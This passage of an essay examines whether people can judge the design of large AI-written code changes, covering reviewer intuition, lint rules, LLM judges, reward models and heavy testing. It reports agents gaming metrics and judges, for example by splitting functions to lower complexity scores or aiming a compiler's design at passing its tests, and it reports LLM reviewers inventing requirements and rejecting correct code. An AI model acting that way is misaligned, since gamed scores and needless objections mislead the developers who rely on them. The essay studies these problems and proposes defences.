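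That rule would sometimes count against good work. Torvalds's pointer to a pointer looks odd to a programmer who has never seen one, and some changes are large even when they're well designed. A conventional design also looks fine even where it doesn't suit the problem.

### Polish without care

In October 2025 the programmer Patrick Stevens explained in *LLMs sanding off the edges* why experienced programmers may no longer be able to judge code at a glance when AI wrote it. He suspects that he judges quality at a glance mostly by style, such as word choice or an inconsistency that someone who understood the problem wouldn't have written. This works fairly well for human authors, because people who take care over style have usually taken care over the design, but language models can imitate a competent engineer's style without being competent.

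Stevens worries most about a loop in which Claude writes code and GPT-5 reviews it until both models approve. He thought GPT-5 was excellent at finding local bugs but didn't trust its taste in design. Each round removes faults that GPT-5 can detect, which are often the ones that would have made a person suspicious, so a bad design could come out looking better without having improved.

Both models are now old, and Stevens was describing unease rather than a measurement. But AI review of AI-written code has become routine, as it had at the company that He and colleagues studied. The problem would be made worse by a habit Kahneman and Klein describe, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A reviewer might replace the hard question of whether code will be easy to change with the easier one of whether it looks like a good engineer's work.

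Polishing code improves its names, comments and descriptions but leaves the number of files and branches unchanged, so a reviewer who counts those is harder to fool than one who judges by the tone of the code. However, agents can polish the structure too once a tool flags it, as Chapados and colleagues' agents did when they split up their complex functions.

Many practitioners share the worry. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes one who says that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and proposes that polish makes reviews shallower. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. The more carefully respondents read generated code, the less often they accepted it because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and the less often they later found bugs in code they had accepted (−0.53). These are self-reports, and a cautious person might give the more flattering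 answer to every question.

### What a weaker glance would cost

Invented numbers show how much is at stake. Suppose half of 100 large diffs have a faulty design. A reviewer's glance catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. Then 10 faulty diffs and 40 good ones pass:

faulty share of what passes = 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%

If polish cuts the catch rate to 50%, 25 faulty diffs pass along with the same 40 good ones, and the share rises to 25/65, or 38%. The reviewer could respond by flagging anything slightly doubtful. Say that this restores the catch rate to 80% but also flags half the good diffs:

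| Reviewer | Faulty diffs caught | Good diffs flagged | Faulty share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled glance | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Same glance, polished code | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| More suspicious glance, polished code | 80% | 50% | 29% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suspicion helps, but the reviewer now sends 25 good diffs back to their authors unnecessarily. Suspicion lowers the threshold for rejecting a diff without making faulty diffs easier to tell from good ones.

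The result also depends on how common faults are. If only one diff in ten is faulty, 2.7% of the diffs that pass the skilled glance are faulty, and polish raises this to 6.5%. But the skilled glance then flags 18 good diffs for every 8 faulty ones, and reviewers who are wrong that often may stop trusting their own suspicions.

The closest measurements come from the assertion experiment, in which programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the right ones. If half the assertions had been wrong, 41% of those they accepted would have been wrong. They judged small statements about code and weren't limited to a glance, so that figure may not apply to judging the design of large diffs at a glance.

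### Whether reviewers are suspicious enough

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests. They put more weight on the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept a revision that had passed its automatic checks without asking for more explanation. For refactorings, 146 were less willing when the revision was AI-generated and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. The order and wording of the questions probably exaggerated the difference, but it makes sense for reviewers to be most wary of changes to structure, where tests are least informative.

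The evidence on human reviewers is less clear. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at those parts for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, but their eye movements suggested they were no more thorough. The study didn't measure whether they found more faults.

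Some reviewers also say they can recognise AI-written code by its look. One, quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), says he or she can tell after five minutes with a pull request of one or two thousand lines. Nobody checked this claim, and where agents write nearly everything, reviewers learn almost nothing about a diff's quality from knowing that an agent wrote it.

### A compiler too large to read

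In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that a team of Claude agents had written. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, assessed Claude's compiler. Reading all the code at 400 lines an hour would have taken 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) describes spending "some time" with the repository, including its design documents and commit history. He saw that the first major commit had set out the basic architecture, divided into the classic stages, and he recognised concepts from LLVM by name. He judged the design to be competent textbook work, something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

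He was less happy with several choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem. He inferred from these that the compiler wouldn't work well on programs beyond its test suite, and he thought its list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this.

This is good evidence that an expert can say something useful about code that is too long to read in a reasonable time. Lattner found the weak choices despite the polished design documents, which he called "pretty amazing". But this example meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost as well as any case could. Compilers have had a settled architecture for decades, their failures are usually unmistakable, and Lattner has spent much of his career on them. Few reviewers know an online shop's delivery rules as well as he knows compilers.

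The bug reports already existed when he wrote, so his verdict also wasn't a blind prediction. Nobody compared it with the verdicts of other experts working independently.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested how accurately experts judge the design of large AI-written diffs at a glance. A good test would need a measure of design quality that doesn't rely on opinion. Researchers could have agents write two working versions of each of 100 large changes, then have programmers make the same follow-up changes to both versions. The version that takes fewer hours to change, with fewer new bugs, has the better design.

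Reviewers who haven't seen those results would choose between the two versions after one minute, ten minutes or a full day. As in the mammogram studies, some reviewers should be novices, and everyone should see some pairs twice, weeks apart. The researchers should also record how often the shorter version wins. In SlopCodeBench, line count predicted later trouble better than erosion did, and if experts can't do better than line count, a program that counts lines could replace their quick judgments.

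One way to test Stevens's worry is to have a model rewrite the names, comments and description of the worse version without changing its structure. If reviewers then choose that version more often, the polish is misleading them.

The later changes would cost the most, because four two-hour tasks on each of 200 versions would take 1,600 hours of programmers' time. Agents could make the changes for much less, but the experiment would then show which designs are easy for agents to change, and people might find different ones easy.

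## How far taste can be automated

According to premise 5, no automatic judge assesses design as well as a skilled reader. Nobody can test this directly yet, because nobody has measured how well skilled readers assess design. But programmers already leave some decisions about code to machines, starting with those that need the least judgement.

### Rules that a program can check

A formatter fixes the layout of code, and a linter searches code for patterns that a team has banned. Lint rules can reach well into design. The online shop could ban lines like this one everywhere except in the folder for delivery companies:

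```python
if carrier == "red":
```

The linter would then have rejected the 4,610-line rescheduling change, which repeated such branches in 14 files, before any reviewer opened it.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that relies heavily on such rules. The company's agent Codex wrote every line of the team's product. Each area of the program has six layers in a fixed order, from data types to the user interface, and a linter rejects code that depends on another layer in the wrong direction. Other rules limit file length and govern data type names. When code breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for the agent to fix it.

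Somebody has to foresee a mistake before a lint rule can catch it, and the shop's programmers would probably think of this rule only after the branches had caused trouble. An agent can also obey the rule without improving the design:

```python
days = {"red": 2, "blue": 3}[carrier]
```

This line contains no comparison, so the linter accepts it. If the agent puts it in all 14 files, a programmer still has to edit 14 files when the shop signs up another delivery company.

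Complexity metrics apply to any function, so nobody has to foresee a particular mistake. But agents can lower the count by cutting functions up, as they mostly did in Chapados and colleagues' experiment, and the count ignores names. These two functions both have a cyclomatic complexity of 2:

```python
def late_refund(order):
    if order.days_late > 3:
        return order.total * 0.1
    return 0

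def f(a):
    if a.b > 3:
        return a.c * 0.1
    return 0
```

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) replaced the names and comments in 230 short Java programs with meaningless ones. This made the programs much harder to understand but left the number of branches unchanged.

### Principles written for agents

A written principle can cover cases that no pattern matches, because a model interprets it. Lopopolo's team keeps what it calls golden principles in the repository. One is that agents should use shared helper functions instead of writing their own, and another is that they should not guess the structure of incoming data. Background agents regularly look for code that violates the principles and submit small refactorings, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Before this, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' code.

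The team first put all its guidance in one large file, which left less room for the task itself, and agents could not tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. When a written rule doesn't work well enough, the engineers turn it into a lint rule.

Principles can also record choices that most reviewers would question. The team had Codex write a helper for running tasks in parallel instead of using an existing package, because agents can read and change code in the repository more easily than code outside it. A judge without that explanation might reasonably call the helper needless duplication.

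The product grew to about a million lines in five months through roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of about 670 lines each. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reading everything at 400 lines an hour would have taken each engineer almost six hours a day. People may review the code but don't have to.

This account is limited evidence of good design. OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo reports no comparison with a similar product that people designed, and also says the team doesn't know how well the architecture of such a system stays coherent over years.

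### Checks from a team's old reviews

Most teams have never written their principles down, but they have years of review comments. In October, Cate Huston (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, tried to turn such comments into a gate that pull requests must pass before human review. Claude agents collected 4,176 comments and summaries by twelve reviewers of an open-source project. They found about 300 patterns in the reviewers' objections, grouped these into themes and wrote 57 checks. They then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests, as the first reviewer had seen them.

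More than half of the pull requests failed at least one check. The agents also looked at whether the original review had raised each problem:

| Kind of check | Checks | Problems raised by people or review bots | Problems raised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style guide | 11 | 32% | 22% |
| Tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Lint rules and scripts | 26 | 10% | 5% |
| Judgement | 12 | 75% | 43% |

Automation would help most where the work needs the least judgement. People missed 95% of the problems that a lint rule or script could find, and few people can keep 26 such rules in mind while they read. The figures for problems that need judgement are probably too high, because the checks came from these reviewers' comments and the agents could see the review history.

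It isn't clear that the missed problems did any harm. Of the 345 that the agents could trace, 20 were in lines that a later fix changed, compared with about 17 expected from other new code in the same pull requests. But the follow-up lasted only 2 to 42 days, and Huston points out that it measures bugs rather than the slower harm from a poor architecture.

The agents also found 16 norms that they advised against enforcing, because authors had objected, sometimes with good reason. Only half of the reviewers ever raised the most common architectural rule, which concerns how a piece of code gets the other parts it needs. A machine could already enforce that rule on everyone, but the team would first have to agree on it.

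### Models that judge refactorings

Unlike a branch count, an LLM judge can consider names, purpose and structure together. Given a rubric, as in FrontierCode, it answers narrower questions one at a time.

In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) gave two models 146 pairs of Java code from before and after a refactoring. A developer had moved some lines into a new method in 84 pairs and renamed a variable in the other 62. The models were given only the code and had to choose the version that was clearer and easier to maintain. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the human reviewers on 91.8% of the pairs and LLaMA 4 Scout on 82.9%.

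These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The refactored version was the right answer in every pair and always came second in the prompt, so a program that always chose the second version would have scored 100%. The human verdict was also fairly weak, because the researchers selected pairs in which two reviewers agreed that the refactoring was correct, and a correct refactoring isn't always an improvement.

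The comparison between the two models has a similar problem. Amorim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their published counts give a very different result. The models gave the same answer on 115 pairs, or 78.8%. Since both chose the refactored version so often, they would have matched on about 76.6% by chance:

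kappa = (0.788 − 0.766) ÷ (1 − 0.766) ≈ 0.09

When one model flagged a refactoring as doubtful, the other usually didn't. If the flags had come from real weaknesses in the code, the models should have flagged the same refactorings more often.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also ran into one-sided answers. In the pilot they describe in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, the preferred item came first in 95.6% of the pairs. Researchers can avoid this by showing each pair in both orders and including changes that made the code worse.

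Amorim and colleagues examined the 33 pairs on which at least one model disagreed with the reviewers. They attributed 13 of the disagreements to missing context, such as data that the new method shared with the rest of its class. They attributed another 10 to a model misreading what the code did, for example by treating moved lines as deleted, and 8 to a model giving too much weight to tidy style. Moved methods accounted for 24 of the 33, so the models did worse on the refactoring that depends more on surrounding code. Both models are much weaker than the best current ones.

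### Reviewers that find too much

A model that approves nearly every refactoring may still object to code that needs no change. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and some did so far more often when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. In their explanations, the models mostly claimed errors in the logic, but in 14.1% of them they invented a requirement.

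A November replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), found far fewer false rejections when six newer models received the same programs and prompts. On the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct when asked to explain and fix, compared with an average of 60.7% for the original models. Farrag then found defects in 79 of the programs labeled correct, so some of the rejections were right. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

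Asking for explanations and fixes helps the reviewer enough to justify the extra false rejections. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, it adds about two false rejections and yields nine fixes that pass the tests.

Both studies concern correctness, where a test can show that an objection is wrong. Objections to a design are harder to refute. Farrag cites earlier research in which an LLM judge was too strict because it required unnecessary error handling. An agent that revised its code to satisfy such a judge would add the kind of checks that programmers complain about.

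Repeating a review can make the results worse. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that one round of review worked best, because a second creates pressure to report new problems even if none remain. It recommends running several independent reviews rather than several in a row. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review over several rounds, likewise attributes most false alarms to models criticizing too much on too little evidence. Models sometimes continued to report a defect after the author had fixed it. The same problems could affect teams like Lopopolo's, where agents review and revise each change until every agent reviewer approves it.

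Models also tend to keep rewriting code that is already readable, though they make fewer changes after a few rounds. Peitek and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of Java programs five times in a row. The programs came from teaching material and already followed good practice. The first round left 45% of the lines unchanged, and the fifth left 92%. By then the average program had grown from under 60 lines of code to about 73, and the number of methods had roughly doubled to six.

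The versions with meaningless names or no comments ended up with about the same number of lines and methods. This suggests the model applies a fairly stable standard of readable code, with more and smaller methods and hardly any comments within the code. A judge can apply such a standard very consistently and still be wrong about what makes the next change easier.

### Training on people's preferences

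AI companies can also train a model to make the choices that people make. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give a higher score to the one they preferred. The difference between two scores stands for a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Training then makes the original model more likely to produce answers with high scores. For software design, each pair could be two working versions of the same change, and the refactorings in CodeTaste could supply some of these pairs.

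Training a model on raters' choices between diffs teaches it the preference of a group, which may or may not predict how later changes will go. Raters who spend five minutes on two diffs can compare names and length, but they can't tell which version will cause trouble in a year. Amorim and colleagues suspect that this training explains why their models rewarded tidy style, but they didn't test it.

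Companies already treat such agreement as a goal. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful", meaning that experienced practitioners would think more highly of its results.

Experts' preferences can be very noisy. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. At first, the ratings matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Discussion among the raters and a focus on clearer cases helped, and Anthropic estimates that people agree with 77% of the labels on the final 92 pairs. The best model agreed with 60%. Preferences about code may be less noisy, but a company would need to check before training on them.

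### When the benefit comes a year later

One argument for a limit to automation is based on the delay between a design choice and its consequences. Training can reward the shop's agent for storing dates as text as soon as the tests pass, but when the resulting problems appear a year later, nobody feeds them back to the model as a lower score. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* notes that there is neither plentiful training data nor a reliable reinforcement learning signal for choosing an engineering design, although its author now expects models to acquire taste anyway.

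In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models have trouble choosing the better direction when the evidence for it comes later. They collected 502 points at which an agent could have gone in either of two directions and one later turned out better. A model saw the work up to that point and chose a direction. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0% when the evidence came from substantial later work. Two models barely improved when they reasoned for longer.

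The same study also offers an answer, which is to use the later work to label the earlier decisions. Pan and colleagues trained a small model on the reasoning of a copy of itself that had been told which direction was better. On decisions from unseen programming tasks, its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When an agent received the trained model's choices as advice, its success rate on 41 tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Some of that gain may have come from showing the agent where the important decisions were, since the researchers had found those points in earlier attempts at the same tasks.

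The delay in this study was still short, because the agent learned the outcome from tests or scores within the same task, whereas the shop learns about its dates from next year's work. Developers of AI models could shorten that wait by having agents make the later changes immediately. Comparing two designs on ten later changes, with five attempts at each, would take 100 agent runs for a single training label. That is expensive but possible. However, the model would learn which designs suit agents rather than people.

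### Facts outside the code

Another argument is that the best design depends on facts that aren't in the code. If the shop is about to sign up an eighth delivery company, the programmers should make companies easy to add. If it is about to give all its deliveries to one company, they should delete most of the code for the others. A judge that sees only the diff can't tell which design is better, however capable it is.

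Lopopolo's reply is to write such facts down where agents can read them. The team treats a decision made in a chat as unknown to the agent until somebody records it in the repository. A newly hired programmer would need the same record, so this argument is about access to information.

The reply works for facts that somebody knows are relevant. But experienced maintainers also remember an outage from four years ago when they see code that resembles its cause, and they may never have thought to write it down. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's post, therefore predicts that written guides and automatic checks will capture only part of developers' experience. Sometimes the information doesn't exist yet because the team hasn't made a decision, as with the 16 disputed norms in Huston's project. A model with access to every old discussion could only have reported that people disagreed.

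### Code written to please the judge

The last argument concerns what happens when an agent learns from the judge's score. Suppose the score adds up two things, the quality of the design and its superficial appeal:

score = quality + appeal

If quality and appeal vary independently and equally, and both follow a bell curve, then a version that scores ten points above average is on average five points better in quality. Now suppose training teaches the agent many new ways to add appeal, which doubles the spread of appeal. Quality then accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores, because variance grows with the square of the spread. A version that the same judge scores ten points above average is now only two points better in quality on average.

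Agents can already improve a score more than they improve the code, as Chapados and colleagues saw with erosion. Patrick Stevens worries about the same problem when a person judges AI-polished code.

A developer can make it harder for an agent to game a judge by keeping a second judge out of training. If the first judge's scores continue to rise while the second's stay flat, the agent is probably learning to exploit the first. FrontierCode tests whether bad code can get good scores on a rubric before using it. Neither method removes the problem, because the two judges may share a weakness and an agent may find a trick the tests missed. The best protection is to score an outcome that doesn't depend on how appealing the code looks, such as the number of files a programmer has to edit to add a delivery company.

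### Taste in research, where outcomes have scores

AI research has outcomes of this kind, and models now do well on a test of taste in that field. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, such as preparing training data for a language model, the tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every case, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. The final score came from test data that the model never saw.

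The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and had the same 40 hours on one processor. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, for the same score

The multiplier is 2 if an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from everyone's score barely changed its result. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

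This is strong evidence that machines can acquire taste. Experts use the word for choosing a promising experiment before knowing the result, and a model did that better than experts under the same conditions.

TasteVal doesn't show that Opus 5.5 designs software better than experts do, because its scoring usually took less than ten minutes and nobody had to maintain the experiments' code afterwards. In a variant of four tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but this variant is closer to software design, where a programmer also has to decide what a good result looks like.

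TasteVal also gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose good ones. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested this in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Similarly, agents in CodeTaste carried out refactorings that they couldn't find for themselves.

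A software team could quickly score some design decisions. Before accepting either version of the rescheduling feature, the shop could have an agent add an eighth delivery company to both, then compare how many files it edited and how many tests failed. The score would be hard to fake and available within hours, but it would cover only the change that somebody thought to try.

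## Ways to keep quality without reading every diff

The argument's conclusion might not follow even if all five of its premises are true. A reviewer has to judge a 5,000-line diff at a glance only if such a diff reaches review and the team depends on the reviewer to find its faults. Teams have tried to avoid one or the other of these conditions by settling the design earlier, splitting up the work, testing much more heavily and having people read only the risky changes.

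### Settling the design before the code exists

The shop's 4,610-line rescheduling change went wrong because the agent wrote each delivery company's transit time into the code. A programmer could have prevented this with one sentence in the request, telling the agent to keep those times in the database.

ezyang would have programmers treat an agent as "a really fast typist" and make it justify anything that looks odd. Beginners should also spend some time approving every edit as it comes. They still read all the code, but in small pieces and while they remember what they asked for. The agent can then go only as fast as one person can follow, so the team gives up much of the extra output.

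A more ambitious approach is to read a plan and skip the code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, leaves line-by-line checking to an automatic gate and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani considers this rational for someone with no large team and no ten-year-old system to maintain.

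Dex Horthy, too, recommended reading plans instead of code, until the practice failed at his company, HumanLayer. In Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?*, he says that after six months the team had to replace large parts of its system. He had expected reviewers to read a 200-line plan instead of 2,000 lines of code, but a 1,000-line plan tended to produce about 1,000 lines. The code also sometimes departed from the plan, so a reviewer had to keep both in mind. He now advises, "Please read the code." This is one company's experience, but HumanLayer had started to build a product around its planning method, so Horthy had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

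He still wants people involved before the code exists. His team now has the agent write about 200 lines on the current state of the code, the intended result, the patterns it found and the questions it can't answer. A two-page outline then gives the order of the work and how to check each phase. The old planning prompt had more than 85 instructions, and for about half of users the agent skipped the instructions to offer options and ask for feedback. Those users got a plan with every decision already made, so they were in much the same position as a reviewer with a finished diff.

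Some things about a design only become clear once someone builds it. ezyang writes that programmers learn things from writing, testing and deploying code that they couldn't easily work out by thinking. Horthy and a collaborator ran into this when they tried to remove some dependencies from the Java library Parquet, according to his speaker page on the AI Engineer conference site. Once they understood the architectural problems, they threw away their research and plans and went back to a whiteboard. Agents make this less painful, because an agent can build a rough version that the team learns from and deletes before settling the design.

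Early design still requires taste. A programmer who doesn't see why storing dates as text is a problem won't object to it in an outline either. But that programmer can read the whole outline and take time to judge it.

### Smaller changes in a sensible order

*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) lists good review habits drawn from earlier research, starting with small changes. It cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, in which the size of reviews was among the three biggest difficulties. Osmani tells programmers to have their agents make small commits.

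The order matters as well as the size. The shop could divide the rescheduling feature like this:

1. Move each delivery company's transit time into the database, without changing what customers see.
2. Add a function that lists the days available for an order.
3. Save the customer's choice and send it to the warehouse.
4. Add the page where the customer chooses.

The first change contains the main design decision and might be 60 lines long. The reviewer can reject it before any other code depends on it. Horthy prefers vertical slices, where each change adds a little working behaviour that reviewers can try. In the shop's case, the first slice might let customers of a single delivery company move their delivery by one day.

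Splitting a change adds waiting without reducing the reading, since 25 pull requests of 200 lines take as long to read as one of 5,000. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr.ca, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the delay. If each of the 25 changes waits four hours for a reviewer, and the agent starts the next one only after approval, the work spends 100 hours in the queue. The agent could perhaps have written all of it in an afternoon. If the agent carries on without waiting, an objection to the second change might spoil the 23 built on top of it. Programmers faced the same choice before agents, but a four-hour wait mattered less when the next change took two days to write.

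A fault can also build up unnoticed across small diffs, like the seven nearly identical pairs of branches in Claude Opus 4.7's program, so somebody has to look at the whole program now and then.

An agent can deliver a bad design in 25 tidy pieces. The person who divides the work needs taste, because the best places to divide it are usually the boundaries between well-designed modules.

### Testing instead of review

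Luu trusts unreviewed code because of the low bug count at Centaur, the processor company. Centaur achieved this with about 20 test engineers for 20 designers, and Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the total effort. About 80% of its test machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated old ones. Luu argues that a thousand different tests find more bugs than one test run a thousand times. A group once read all the code as an experiment and found only a few bugs. Luu admits that people with more practice at review would have found more, but doubts that even the best reviewers could match an average Centaur test engineer.

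When a program invents the inputs, nobody has typed in the expected results, so the tests need rules that hold for every input. The shop could use these for rescheduling:

- Customers can change only their own orders.
- The warehouse always has the same date as the order page.
- Moving a delivery and then moving it back leaves the order as it was.

The testing program would generate thousands of customers, orders and requests and look for any that break a rule. Testing the first two rules would expose the missing ownership check and the missing message to the warehouse. A quick look at the diff doesn't reveal faults like these, even to an expert, so heavy testing is clearly the better way to find them.

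But somebody has to think of the rules, and Luu finds that random tests designed by agents miss basic things. This is dangerous in a project that takes in hundreds of changes a day, because "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade". Luu's partial remedy is a program that turns customers' support tickets into bug fixes and tries to add a test that would have caught each bug.

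StrongDM's software factory, where nobody writes or reviews code, takes a similar approach. McCarthy describes scenarios, which are stories about what a user wants to do. The team often keeps them outside the code base, so that agents can't rewrite them to match the code. The team measures success as a proportion:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs of the scenarios

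The team also built working copies of services its software depends on, such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate dangerous failures. Willison, who had seen a demonstration, presents the team in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) as an example of what Dan Shapiro calls the Dark Factory. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* is more critical because StrongDM makes security software yet treats human review as an obstacle. McCarthy explains the method but gives no bug counts, so his account doesn't show how well it works.

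Cate Huston points out that most teams aren't building from scratch. Their people and agents work on the same legacy code, which she compares to self-driving cars sharing the road with human drivers. Such a team would have to write scenarios for years of undocumented behaviour.

HumanLayer also stopped reviewing its agents' code in July 2025, for about four months according to Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026). Then a problem came up that the agents couldn't solve, and Horthy had to investigate code he no longer knew. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports that he now argues no amount of work on the tools around the model will make such factories succeed at scale. One failure with models from 2025 can't support a claim that broad, but his explanation is more persuasive. A test can confirm that a bug is gone without showing that the fix has made two parts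 of the program depend on each other, and the team may not find out until a change to one part breaks the other months later.

To check design, Luu has agents review the work in the style of well-known programmers, and the one that imitates Linus Torvalds tends to resist needless complexity. These reviews reduce how often Luu has to step in, but agents left alone for a week still get much less done than agents Luu checks daily. Heavy testing can catch bugs in place of a reviewer, but it doesn't replace taste, because someone still has to notice when code that passes its tests is getting too complicated. Luu gives only part of that job to a model.

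### Reading only the changes that matter most

Osmani suggests matching the amount of review to the harm a mistake could do. A change to a setting would get an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payments would get a security check and review by two different AIs and a person who owns that system. For his own projects, he has agents sort the waiting pull requests by risk. He confirms the safe ones in a few minutes, reads the dangerous ones carefully and never merges automatically.

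Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, says that the author must understand and test the change, then ask colleagues about specific decisions, such as the name of a new public interface or whether a new default value could cause a failure. If the author has no questions, the description should say so. A team with enough trust and good automated checks can then merge the change without a reviewer reading it.

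This depends on the author recognising which decisions matter. Someone who let the agent store dates as text without thinking about it won't ask colleagues about that choice. Nearly half the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said authors are unable to explain their own changes more often than before AI tools, so the problem is probably common.

The Claude Code team uses a classifier to determine whether a pull request needs approval from nobody, one person or two (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and unresolved findings from the AI reviewers block the merge. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number of merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly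 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

Those are good results for that much extra code, but Anthropic sells the tools. The team also had several other safeguards, so nobody can say how much the sorting contributed. Osmani is one of Wang's co-authors, so this isn't independent support for his advice. The team judges its process by reverts and incidents, and a bad design may cause neither for a long time.

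Sorting by the chance of failure can therefore miss structural faults, such as the shop's decision to store delivery dates as text, which breaks nothing when it is added. It would be better for the classifier to estimate how hard each change would be to undo. In *Light and Dark*, Osmani wants people to look at any decision that will shape a year's work or more. A team can partly enforce this with simple rules, such as requiring a person to approve every new database column and every change to a public interface. A reviewer would then see the decision about delivery dates as a two-line change to the database.

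That reviewer still needs taste to see that the column should hold a date, and so does whoever decides which changes a person should review. But the team uses that taste on far fewer lines, and uses some of it earlier, when writing the rules.

### What Houck and Laycock disagree about

Brian Houck of DX and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed about what a team loses when it sorts changes by risk and nobody reads the low-risk ones. They debated this on a panel in 2026 and then in writing.

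In an article published in August, Houck says he thinks shared understanding is the most valuable product of code review. By reading each other's code, colleagues spread knowledge of the architecture, come to feel jointly responsible for it and teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. He would have AI do the routine work and direct people to the changes where their judgement matters. He doesn't want people to review more, since developers in earlier research ideally wanted to give review about 7% of their time. He accepts that AI should cut the time spent on review, as long as people still learn as much from it.

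In September, Laycock (2026) replied in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* by asking why teams should leave this work until review. Laycock argues that teams should compare alternative designs before building one, and that junior engineers learn more by working beside an experienced colleague than by reading the finished solution. Automatic checks can enforce the agreed architecture. In Laycock's view, an AI agent that imitates the human reviewer would only be "automating the ceremony". Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental change to the architecture, a sensitive security boundary or code the team doesn't feel confident about.

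They both want machines to do the routine checks and people to look at risky changes, and they both worry about teams that no longer understand their own software. Neither defends review mainly as a way to find bugs. *socialize the plan* (2026) similarly reports that most senior engineers its author knows have long doubted that review finds enough defects to justify the effort.

Houck and Laycock differ on whether people learn a system better by reading finished changes or by making the decisions together beforehand. If people learn more by reading, the team loses some understanding with each change it leaves unread, and Houck is right to be cautious. If they learn more by deciding together, most reading after the fact is a waste of time, as Laycock believes.

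Neither Houck nor Laycock has a direct comparison of the two approaches. The research Houck relies on shows that reviews spread knowledge, but not that they do it better than pair programming. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, and those reviews probably taught the authors little. Laycock's approach has the weakness that Horthy found in plans, since an agent may build something other than what the team agreed on. A team that designs together but rarely reads the code could end up with a shared understanding that doesn't match the system.

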